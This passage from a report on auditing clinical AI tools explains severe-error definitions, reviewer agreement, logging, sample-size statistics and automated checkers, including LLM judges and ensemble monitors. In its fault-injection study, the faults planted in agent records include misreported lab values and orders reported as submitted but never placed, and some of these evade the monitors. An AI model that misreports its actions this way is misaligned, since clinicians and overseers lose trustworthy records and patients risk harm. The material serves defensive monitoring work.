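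Some errors can be classed as either omission or commission. Agweyu and colleagues' reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 of AI Consult's responses and classed 37 of those as major safety concerns. A later audit described most of the 37 as omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. Another auditor might call an endorsement an error of commission. Whether the hospital counts such cases matters more than how it labels them, so it should specify in its definition whether failing to correct a clinician's mistake is an error by the tool.

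### Severe errors in NOHARM

Wu and colleagues built NOHARM, a set of test cases, to measure both kinds of error. They started with 100 real cases from Stanford Health Care in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. The newest version, from 2026, adds 1,000 variants in which physicians changed details that should not affect the advice.

The researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might do across the 100 cases. Three physicians independently scored each action from 1 to 9, which produced 12,747 annotations. A low score meant that taking the action could harm the patient, and a high score meant that leaving it out could. The researchers treated an error as severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise lowered it to moderate.

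They tested 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. For comparison, the researchers scored a plan to do nothing, which was potentially severe in 37% of cases.

The first version, from 2025, reported a highest rate of 22.2% and attributed 76.6% of errors to omissions. The second version used the same annotations, but the researchers tested different models and added the variants, on which every model did worse, so the rise to 24.6% does not mean that models became more dangerous. Neither version estimates how often patients come to harm, because the researchers chose the cases and most came from outpatients who were not acutely ill.

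The newest version also includes a randomised trial with 101 US generalist physicians. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans on whether they included the right actions and avoided wrong ones, with more weight on errors that could do more harm. Physicians scored higher with access to AI, but still below the best models working alone. They often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. If they had added all the recommendations it gave them to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or those recommendations alone.

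The trial supports giving physicians access to such a tool, but its main score mixes severe errors with milder ones, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate how many severe errors the tool would prevent. The scoring may also have favoured the models, because the researchers built the list of actions from the suggestions of eight LLMs. A physician might have got no credit for a useful action that no model had suggested.

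### One chest-pain summary under two definitions

Suppose a 74-year-old man arrives in an emergency department with chest pain. His chart shows that he takes apixaban, an anticoagulant, which prevents blood clots but makes bleeding more likely. An AI tool summarises the chart for the doctor and lists all his medicines except apixaban. The doctor suspects a heart attack and considers giving heparin, another anticoagulant.

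The worst plausible injury is bleeding into the brain, which could kill the patient (category I) or disable him permanently (category G). It is not the most likely result, because the doctor might decide against heparin, and most patients given both drugs would not have a major bleed. If he did bleed, doctors could counteract the drugs but might not be able to reverse the brain damage. There is a good chance someone would catch the omission, since the patient might mention the apixaban or a pharmacist might check the full medication list.

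One hospital might define severe errors broadly, as those that could plausibly cause death or permanent injury when a clinician relies on the output. Another might define them narrowly, as those that would probably cause such harm despite the usual checks. Both definitions are reasonable, but the summary contains a severe error only under the broad one.

Suppose a panel reads 1,000 summaries and finds 20 severe errors under the broad definition. In 12 of them, harm would be unlikely or a pharmacist would probably prevent it, so only 8 are severe under the narrow definition. The severe-error rate is 2% under the broad definition and 0.8% under the narrow one. A hospital that switched from the broad definition to the narrow one would report a 60% fall in the rate even if the tool had not changed.

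The broad definition is better for monitoring the tool, because the narrow one also depends on the hospital's other checks. If pharmacists stopped checking medication lists at night, a reviewer using the narrow definition might have to reclassify identical summaries as severe. But reviewers using the broad definition will disagree about what is plausible. Worked examples can reduce that disagreement, and the apixaban summary could be one.

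### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers tend to agree less about safety than about other qualities of an answer. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, four clinicians rated answers that health workers in Lagos, Nigeria, had written with help from an LLM. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when reviewers always agree, was 0.71 for completeness and 0.50 for safety. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study about bone injuries, reviewers also agreed least about harm.

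A simple percentage of agreement can be misleading when severe errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 20 of 1,000 notes as severe, but only 10 of those notes are the same. They agree on 980 notes, or 98%. Because both leave most notes unmarked, chance alone would produce about 96.1% agreement. For two reviewers,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which gives (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49. Of the 30 notes that at least one reviewer marked, they agreed on only a third.

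In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners reviewing patients' records agreed 92.9% of the time about whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12. Even perfect agreement can be uninformative. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, three reviewers gave identical safety scores to all 120 answers, but nearly all the scores were 4 or 5 out of 5, so the study hardly tested whether they would agree about a dangerous answer.

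Raters sometimes disagree by more than one level. Clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* rated how chatbots responded to people at risk of suicide. Their overall agreement was fairly high, at 0.77 on a scale similar to kappa, but in 63 of the 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". Averaging those two ratings would give a middling score that neither clinician chose.

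Reviewers may agree more often when the question is narrower. In *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, two physicians checked 300 ambulance charts for errors with one drug, epinephrine, and agreed 96% of the time. Some of that agreement may be due to chance, since the figure is a simple percentage. A hospital could still write narrow definitions for specific errors, such as a tenfold overdose or a missing anticoagulant, and keep the general definition for everything else.

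### Double review and a fixed threshold

In double review, two reviewers rate each output without seeing each other's ratings, and a third person settles any disagreement (adjudication). Some hospitals might save time by sending the second reviewer only the outputs that the first one marked. That reviewer could then remove mistaken marks but not find severe errors that the first had missed, so they should also read some of the unmarked outputs.

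The rule for combining ratings also affects the measured rate. Suppose each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of recognising a severe error, independently of the others. If a severe rating has to be unanimous, as in NOHARM, the panel will count about 51 of every 100 severe errors. If two votes are enough, it will count about 90. Requiring unanimity lowers the rate but makes the list of severe errors more dependable.

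One unusual reviewer can also substantially change the measured rate. In the Kenyan audit, a single physician contributed 10 of the 37 major safety concerns. Without those 10, the rate would have fallen from 2.5% of visits to 1.8%. This happened even though the reviewers had attended a half-day workshop and practised on 30 records with reference answers agreed by four other physicians. A hospital should therefore keep each reviewer's original ratings as well as the final decision.

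Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, recommend setting thresholds in advance for the tool's intended use and local context. Otherwise, a change in the reported rate may come from the scoring alone, as it did in VALID. If a hospital has to change its definition, it can score at least one month's sample under both the old and new definitions to measure the effect.

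Reviewers can also become stricter or more lenient while the definition stays the same. To detect this, the hospital can mix some previously rated outputs into each new sample without identifying them. If reviewers rate these outputs differently than before, their standards have changed.

### What to log

Reviewers can judge an output only if the hospital has kept the right information. The table lists what they would need for the chest-pain summary.

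| What to log | In the chest-pain case | What reviewers could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The chart as it stood when the tool ran | Whether the chart listed apixaban |
| Retrieved evidence | Earlier notes that the software found and added to the prompt | Whether the search missed the drug or the model left it out |
| Output | The exact summary that the doctor saw | Whether the omission came from the tool or from later editing |
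| Actions taken by the tool | Any heparin order that it drafted or submitted | Whether the tool did more than summarise |
| Model and prompt version | The version of each in use at that moment | Whether similar omissions began after an update |
| Clinician's response | Edits, signatures and orders | Whether the doctor relied on the summary |
| Later outcome | Any bleed, stroke or return to hospital | Whether the patient came to harm |

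The hospital has to save the tool's output when it is produced, because running the tool again may give a different answer. In San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged an LLM that used patients' charts to answer questions about sepsis care. The software ran each question several times. When the question was whether a note showed that the patient had already left the hospital, the LLM gave conflicting answers at least once for 36.6% of patients.

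Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard format for such logs. Each time a model runs, the system creates a record with nine fields: the time and an identifying number, the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's intermediate steps (including any documents it retrieved), the output, the outcomes and user feedback. The system opens the record before the model answers, so a record exists even if the model fails. Later messages carry the same identifying number and add the output, the clinician's response or an outcome. A shared number can also link the steps of an agent that runs a model many times for one task.

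The researchers tried MedLog in four places. The tetanus monitor in Ho Chi Minh City produced 3,406 records from 15 patients, and a New York tool that predicts missed appointments produced 2.9 million. The only LLM of the four, in San Diego, prepared quality reports, so the pilots offer little evidence about logging treatment advice or drug orders.

### Privacy, storage and closed systems

The details that make a MedLog record useful also make it sensitive, since they may identify the patient and show what the clinician did after seeing the output. Noori and colleagues suggest restricting access by role and storing references to the medical record instead of copying its contents. In Bern, each record pointed to cells in the hospital's research database. Using references reduces duplicated patient data, but each reference has to lead to the chart as it was when the tool ran. If someone has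 since added apixaban to the medication list, a reviewer who opens the current chart could wrongly fault the tool for leaving it out.

To save storage, a hospital can keep full records during a pilot or after a major update, then keep them only for a sample of outputs or for those that seem risky. Keeping only the risky ones would lose the records of severe errors that nobody suspected, so the sample should include some outputs chosen at random. The hospital also has to keep the full records until late outcomes are known. For clinics with few resources, Noori and colleagues describe a minimal version that records only the header, the model and the output. Reviewers could find an obvious overdose in these records, but not most omissions, because they would not have the input.

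Complete records are harder to get from closed vendor systems. If a hospital's own software sends requests to a model, the hospital can log them without changing the model, but if the product runs entirely on the vendor's servers, the hospital gets only what the vendor provides. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that closed technology makes it difficult to check the safety of AI scribes independently. At Davis, the vendor calculated how much of each draft the physicians had changed, but because of technical problems Taylor and colleagues could get this figure for only 960 of 7,545 notes. A hospital that wants complete records from a closed system should require them in the contract and test the export before clinicians start using the tool.

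## How many outputs must be reviewed

The simplest way to measure a severe-error rate is to draw outputs at random, have experts read them, and assume the experts are right. How many they need to read depends mainly on how rare severe errors are.

### A few hundred reviews are enough for average accuracy

*Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, a study of software that looks for 16 kinds of abnormality on CT scans, used a standard formula to plan its sample:

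n = z² × P(1 − P) / d²

Here P is the proportion the researchers expect to find, d is the margin of error they will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. They expected a sensitivity of 81% and accepted a margin of 10 percentage points, which required about 59 scans with an abnormality. They assumed a quarter of scans would have one, so they needed about 236 scans.

For a note-writing tool that is right 90% of the time, the same formula gives a sample of about 380 notes for a margin of error of 3 percentage points. But if the tool makes a severe error in 1 of every 1,000 notes, a sample of 380 has a 68% chance of containing none. To estimate that rate to within 0.5 per 1,000, reviewers would need to read about 15,000 notes.

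### When reviewers find no severe errors

If a sample contains no severe errors, the usual formula for a margin of error gives zero, as if the reviewers had proved that the tool never makes one. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the common approximations do not apply in this case. The rule of three is a simple alternative.

Suppose the true severe-error rate is p. The chance that one randomly chosen output has no severe error is 1 − p, and the chance that n outputs all have none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

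(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

If reviewers find no severe errors in 300 outputs, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 1 in 100, or 1 in 1,000 if they find none in 3,000.

The standard source for the rule is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk of these events ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. According to the 1995 article, a higher limit does not mean a more dangerous procedure. Likewise, a tool with 300 clean reviews may be as safe as one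 with 3,000, but the hospital has less evidence about it.

Studies of language models often have samples too small to rule out common severe errors. In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, experts found no major errors in 45 ChatGPT answers about a viral infection, but the upper limit of the confidence interval for the error rate was 7.9%. The rule of three gives 6.7%. The published limit is higher because its interval is two-sided, which allows a 2.5% chance that the upper limit falls below the true rate, while the rule of three allows 5%.

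Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals will have a similar limitation at first. According to Healthesystems, a company that manages drug benefits, physicians approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and check them afterwards for the next 1,000. If they reviewed one renewal per patient and found no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate would be 1.2% after the first phase and 0.24%, or about 1 in 400, after the second. From then on, they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. At 5%, it would take 60,000 renewals to reach 3,000 reviews. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents but said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

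### Finding one error in 1,000

Suppose a hospital's note-writing tool makes a severe error in 1 of every 1,000 notes, and experts review 100 randomly chosen notes a week. In a given week, they have about a 10% chance of seeing a severe error. After ten weeks, the chance that they have seen at least one is 63%. It reaches 95% after about 30 weeks, or 3,000 reviews.

After seeing one severe error, the hospital still knows little about the rate. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, suggest reviewing enough cases to expect ten serious events, which means about 1,000 cases if the rate is 1%. They describe this as a minimum for detecting such events and too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers found 10 in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

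The number of outputs reviewed matters, rather than the percentage, unless the hospital reviews a large part of the total. *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* describes a plan to test a chatbot that helps patients prepare for a colonoscopy. Clinicians will review a random 10% of sessions each week. If at least 1% of the sessions reviewed over two weeks contain a major error, the team will look for the cause and increase the share reviewed to 25%. But if clinicians review fewer than 100 sessions in two weeks, a single major error will exceed the 1% threshold. The threshold would therefore differ from a rule to investigate every major error only if patients used the chatbot more than about 1,000 times in two weeks.

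The plan is stricter about critical errors, meaning advice that could directly cause physical harm. A single critical error is enough to suspend the affected part of the chatbot. But the random audit has only a 10% chance of including any particular session, so it would miss most critical errors that happened only once.

### Detecting a doubling

Now suppose that an update doubles the tool's severe-error rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000. The hospital wants an audit with an 80% chance of detecting the doubling (its power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate has not changed. It is looking only for an increase, so the test is one-sided. If it already knows the old rate exactly, the normal approximation gives

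n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.001 and p₁ is 0.002. The answer is about 8,000 reviews.

The approximation is somewhat optimistic, because error counts are whole numbers and the expected counts are small. In 8,000 reviews the hospital would expect 8 severe errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If the alarm were set at 13 errors, a tool whose rate had not changed would trigger it 6.4% of the time, so the hospital has to wait for 14. A tool whose rate had doubled would reach 14 only 73% of the time.

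The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives a more accurate minimum of about 9,100 reviews to meet both requirements. Reviewing 10,000 outputs leaves some margin. The hospital would expect 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one, and could set the alarm at 16, with a 4.9% chance of a false alarm and 84% power. At 100 reviews a week, though, this would take almost two years.

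This calculation assumes a single test at the end. Checking the count every week would produce more false alarms unless the hospital adjusted the threshold. The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the old rate. If the hospital has to estimate that rate from another sample, it needs about 18,500 reviews before the update and another 18,500 after it, even by the normal approximation.

Amoei and colleagues propose checking whether a clinician and a model make errors on the same patients more often than they would by chance. In their example, independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases. Even if the errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would have only a 3% chance of meeting their standard for showing independence, and an audit of 20,000 cases would have a 60% chance.

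### Errors that cluster

All these calculations treat each review as independent evidence. Suppose a hospital has 50 clinics of equal size, and all of the tool's severe errors occur in one of them because of a faulty note template. The overall rate of severe errors is 1 in 1,000. To save effort, the hospital picks ten clinics at random and reviews 300 notes from each. There is an 80% chance that it leaves out the clinic with the faulty template, in which case none of the 3,000 reviews will find a severe error. If it had drawn the 3,000 notes at random from across all 50 clinics, the chance of finding none would have been 5%.

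Less extreme clustering also reduces the information in a sample. If reviewers read m outputs from each clinician, and ρ measures how similar one clinician's outputs are in whether they contain an error, the sample is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent reviews. Suppose reviewers read 30 notes from each of 100 clinicians, chosen from several hundred, and ρ is 0.05. Their 3,000 reviews are worth about 1,220 independent ones. If all were clean, the upper limit would be about 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 1,000.

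*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three commercial AI scribes in which AI reviewers checked 5,898 possible errors and confirmed 10.5% of them. If the possible errors had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would have been 9.7% to 11.3%. Allowing for clustering made it about twice as wide, at 8.9% to 12.1%. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 5,898 possible errors gave only as much precision as about 1,400 independent ones.

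The problem is worse when researchers reuse a few patients. *From risk classification to clinical action* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no major safety errors in 140 chatbot answers about preventing diabetic foot ulcers. If the answers were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 2% for the error rate. But the answers came from five chatbots and only 20 patients, and the researchers treated the patient as the independent unit, which raises the limit to about 14%. Smaller mistakes did cluster by patient, with 7 of the 12 answers that disagreed with the experts about a referral concerning the same two patients.

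A hospital can avoid most of this problem by drawing outputs at random from every clinician, site and day. The sample will then represent the period it came from, though not necessarily the next one.

### Separate limits for each group

A hospital may also want to know whether the tool is safe at each site or for each type of patient. If the hospital divides 3,000 clean reviews equally among ten sites, each site has 300, so the upper limit on its severe error rate is 1 in 100. Lowering every site's limit to 1 in 1,000 would take 30,000 clean reviews.

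Even then, each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low. Across ten sites, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 40%. To keep that chance to about 5%, the hospital would need roughly 5,300 clean reviews per site, or 53,000 in total.

Combining the separate limits, by contrast, makes the overall limit too pessimistic. Ten limits of 1 in 100 average to 1 in 100, but pooling the 3,000 clean reviews gives an overall limit of 1 in 1,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three is deliberately pessimistic and that combining several of its limits compounds the pessimism. A hospital should calculate the overall limit from the pooled reviews.

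Groups matter in the Utah pilot too. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each drug class, not 250 patients in all. That would give more evidence overall, but finding no errors would still leave an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate for any one class, such as anticoagulants.

Uncommon patient groups are the hardest to cover. If 2% of patients have kidney failure, a random sample of 3,000 outputs will include about 60 of them. If reviewers find no errors in those 60, the upper limit on the error rate for this group is still 5%.

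### When reviewers make mistakes

So far this section has assumed that expert reviewers are always right. Even a reviewer most people would consider very good can greatly overstate the rate of severe errors. Suppose a reviewer recognises every severe error but also wrongly marks 1 in every 200 acceptable outputs as severe. In 10,000 outputs with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the reviewer marks all 10 severe errors and about 50 acceptable outputs. The measured rate is then about 6 in 1,000, six times the true rate.

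If the true rate then doubles, the number of marked outputs rises from about 60 to about 70, which could easily be due to chance. By the normal approximation, detecting the doubling with the same power now takes about 39,000 reviews instead of 8,000. A reviewer who became slightly stricter, marking 6 in 1,000 acceptable outputs instead of 5, would also produce the same increase.

Missing some severe errors is less of a problem than wrongly marking acceptable outputs as errors. If a reviewer recognises only 80% of severe errors but never marks an acceptable output, the hospital needs 3,750 reviews instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. The same is true of medical tests. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives the example of a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. With a perfect test, everyone who tests positive has it. If the test wrongly gives a positive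 result to just 1 healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of those who test positive have it. If the test also misses 10% of people with the condition, that figure falls only to 4.5%.

In principle the hospital could correct the measured rate. If s is the reviewer's sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate,

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

With a measured rate of 0.6%, a sensitivity of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, this gives the right answer, 0.1%. But if the hospital believed the false-alarm rate was 0.4%, it would get 0.2%. To measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points, the hospital would have to test the reviewer on about 76,000 outputs already known to be acceptable.

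A better solution is for a second expert to check every output the first marks as an error. In the example, this adds only 60 reviews to the original 10,000. If the second expert wrongly agreed with one in five of the 50 false marks, 10 would remain, and only 10 of the 20 confirmed marks would be real errors. That is a large improvement, but the measured rate would still be twice the true one.

Two experts may not agree often enough for this to work well. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 errors from an experiment on overseeing clinical AI. Their kappa was 0.28 on whether each decision contained an error and 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm. These decisions were probably harder to judge than ordinary outputs, most of which are plainly acceptable. Reviewers agreed more in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating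 Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, where both raters independently confirmed 41 of 44 dangerous responses. The other three depended on one rater's score. Three doubtful cases make little difference among 44, but a random audit of 3,000 notes might find only three severe errors in total.

The instructions can matter even more than the choice of reviewer. Fox and colleagues had the same AI model review the same possible errors under two instructions, and it confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict one and 79.0% under the lenient one. Human reviewers might not respond so strongly, but a tiny fraction of this change would be enough to hide a doubling of the error rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000.

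### What one hospital can measure

There is little evidence about how long these reviews take. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), for example, studied when an AI agent should refer a case to a clinician, but did not measure the clinicians' time. The table below assumes that one expert spends ten minutes on each output. That may be too short to find omissions, and having two experts read everything would double the hours.

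The third column uses the Poisson calculation, which requires enough reviews to expect ten severe errors at the old rate.

| Severe-error rate | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reviews to detect a doubling | Clinician hours to detect a doubling | Time at 100 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 150 | 500 | 83 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 167 | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 2,000 | 333 | 20 weeks |
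| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 1,667 | 100 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 16,667 | 19 years |

A hundred reviews a week take about 17 hours, or almost half of a full-time job. At that pace, a single hospital can realistically measure severe error rates of about 1 in 100 or higher and detect a doubling within a few months. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 200 takes about five months, during which the vendor may well change the model again. Most hospitals can't measure a rate of 1 in 1,000, because a full year of 5,200 reviews would find about five severe errors, giving a confidence interval from about 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 450.

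Having more patients would not help a random audit find more severe errors unless experts also reviewed more outputs. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's clinics have about 400,000 visits a year. If a tool made severe errors in 1 in 1,000 of those visits, it would make about 400 a year, but a random audit of 5,200 visits would find about five. To find more with the same number of reviews, the clinics would have to favour outputs that already looked suspicious.

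A small random audit can still detect a very large increase. If the rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the hospital would need only about 300 reviews, or three weeks' work. It could set the alarm to go off at two severe errors. The chance of finding at least that many would be 4% at the old rate and 80% at the new one.

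## Using automated checkers to find severe errors

Software can check every output, which experts don't have time to do. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, for example, Rohren's team assessed ChatGPT-4 Turbo as a monitor for commercial brain-bleed software. The study covered 332,809 head CT scans from 37 US radiology practices, which experts would need about 55,000 hours to review at ten minutes a scan. But most of a checker's flags can be false, as in the earlier example of 1,000 drafted notes.

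### Fixed rules

A rule checks an output against a condition written in advance. For example, a fixed maximum dose of 10 mg would stop an order for 50 mg but allow 10 mg for a patient who can tolerate only 2.5 mg.

Better rules also use the patient's record. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Neda Ghafouri of the University of Central Florida describes a rule-based checker for agents that order drugs and tests. It checks that each step concerns the right patient, that the agent fetched the required lab result before ordering, and that the dose fits that result. It also checks that the values the agent reports match the record and that the agent submitted the orders it reported submitting.

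Rules give the same answer every time, and staff can see why an output failed. But rules only find errors that someone anticipated. Ghafouri's checker caught none of the 60 cases in which an agent used a valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the clinical AI's output, a scoring guide and whatever evidence the hospital supplies, and returns a verdict or a score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that nearly all relied on written instructions to the judge. Some added worked examples, looked up guidelines or patient records for the judge, or combined several judges' votes.

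LLM judges can assess free text that simple rules can't handle, but how well they agree with experts depends on the task. A separate review of 49 studies, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation but only 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning, where physicians often disagree with each other too. A judge can also be consistently too strict, as VALID's jury of three models was.

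### Comparing several models

A hospital can check image-reading software by running other models on the same scan and comparing their answers. Fang, Johnston and colleagues tested this approach at Stanford on commercial software that detects bleeding in the brain (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025). Their Ensemble Monitoring Model contains five submodels with different designs, trained on 18,370 public head scans to answer the same yes-or-no question as the software. The monitor counts how many submodels agree with the software's answer. It doesn't need access to the software's inner workings, so it can monitor closed products.

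The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 scans.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five submodels agreed with the software | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one submodel disagreed | 848 | 454 |

Disagreement was a useful warning. The software was wrong in 35% of scans where at least one submodel disagreed, compared with 9% where all five agreed.

The monitor was less useful for missed bleeds, which are the more dangerous mistake. The published counts imply that the software missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds, and all five submodels also missed 117 of those. To limit unnecessary reviews, the researchers flagged a "no bleed" answer only if all five submodels disagreed with it. Their accuracy figures imply that this rule caught only about a fifth of the missed bleeds.

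These flags were also more useful when bleeds were more common. When 30% of scans showed a bleed, reviewing the flagged "no bleed" answers raised accuracy by 3.4%, with an unnecessary-review rate of 1.1%. When 5% of scans showed one, accuracy rose by 0.41% and the unnecessary-review rate was 1.4%. Both calculations assume that the radiologist reviewing a flagged scan is always right.

To build such a monitor for another condition, a hospital would need labelled scans to train new submodels. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the brain-bleed monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race.

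### The fault-injection study

To test a checker's sensitivity, researchers need outputs with known errors. Ghafouri created them by fault injection, which means deliberately adding errors to correct records. The study began with 193 records of agents correctly completing tasks in a simulated health-record system, 137 from real agent runs and 56 scripted. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, and 60 copies with harmless changes such as reordered fields. Six LLMs that anyone can download judged every record under eight combinations of evidence and instructions.

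The main measure was the share of faulty records a judge flagged minus the share of their correct counterparts it flagged. A perfect judge would score 1, and a judge that flagged everything would score 0.

When the judges received only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records. They scored −0.01 on faults that left the final answer unchanged. No judge could have done better on those faults, because the input was identical for the faulty and correct versions. Adding the agent's actions raised the score on these faults to nearly 0.5, but the judges still flagged about 40% of correct records. Adding the health-record system's responses as well raised the score to 0.81 and reduced the share of correct records flagged to 7%.

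When judges saw the full record, including the agent's reasoning, their average score across all faults was 0.75. Seeing the reasoning did not improve the overall result and made judges worse at catching laboratory values the agent had misreported. A hospital should therefore give a judge the patient data the tool used and test whether adding the tool's explanation helps.

The table shows the share of each fault type that the rules caught, and the share that a majority of the six judges caught when given the full record.

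| Fault | Number | Rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported as placed but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 90% |
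| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority vote caught 97% of the faults. The dozen or so that escaped both must all have been misreported values, because one of the two methods caught every case of each other fault type. Some judges had the information to catch these. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts and found that in nine, the judge acknowledged the contradiction with the record but still called the agent's work safe.

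A hospital should not expect to catch 97% of real errors, because Ghafouri designed both the faults and the rules, each record contained only one fault, and the tasks were short. The study also can't show how often the rules would flag acceptable work, because every correct record had to pass them to be included.

Of the 416 faults, 12 were of the highest severity: nine tenfold overdoses, two ignored laboratory results and one wrong code. Preset rules assigned the severity levels, without clinician review. With the full record and an instruction to examine each step, five of the six judges flagged all 12. The sixth, MedGemma 27B, which is tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine overdoses, while its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 3 27B, missed none. A hospital therefore shouldn't trust a judge just because it is a medical model, though four misses are too few to show that medical tuning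 generally makes judges worse. Even a judge that caught all 12 could miss up to about 22% of such errors, using the same 95% limit as in the previous section.

### Why most flags are false

In the fault-injection study, faulty records outnumbered correct ones by more than two to one. In a hospital, severe errors might make up 1% of outputs or far fewer, which greatly changes what a flag means. If θ is the severe-error rate, s the checker's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, then

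share of flags that are true = sθ / [sθ + f(1 − θ)].

The best judge in the study, Gemma 3 27B, caught 85% of faults and flagged about 3% of correct records. Ghafouri calculated that 63% of its flags would be correct if 5% of records were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were faulty.

At a rate of 0.1%, 100,000 outputs would contain 100 severe errors. The judge would flag 85 of them, along with 2,997 of the 99,900 acceptable outputs. Only about 3% of the 3,082 flagged outputs would contain severe errors.

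The flags could still save a lot of work. Experts would find one severe error for every 36 flags they read, compared with one in every 1,000 outputs chosen at random. But they would see none of the 15 severe errors the judge missed unless they also read some unflagged outputs.

The 3% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it appears to come from only five wrongly flagged records out of 193. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 6%. At a severe-error rate of 0.1%, the share of flags that are correct could therefore be anywhere from 1.4% to 8%.

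### Correcting the flag rate

The formula that corrected a reviewer's count in the previous section also works for a checker's flags. The flag rate p has two parts, the severe errors that the checker catches and the acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags:

p = sθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) presented for disease screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for LLM judges.

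Suppose a checker flags 3.5% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 85%. If its false-alarm rate is 3%, the estimated severe-error rate is 0.5/82, or 0.6%. If its false-alarm rate is 2.5% instead, the estimate doubles to 1/82.5, or 1.2%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. Rewritten for severe errors, it is

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

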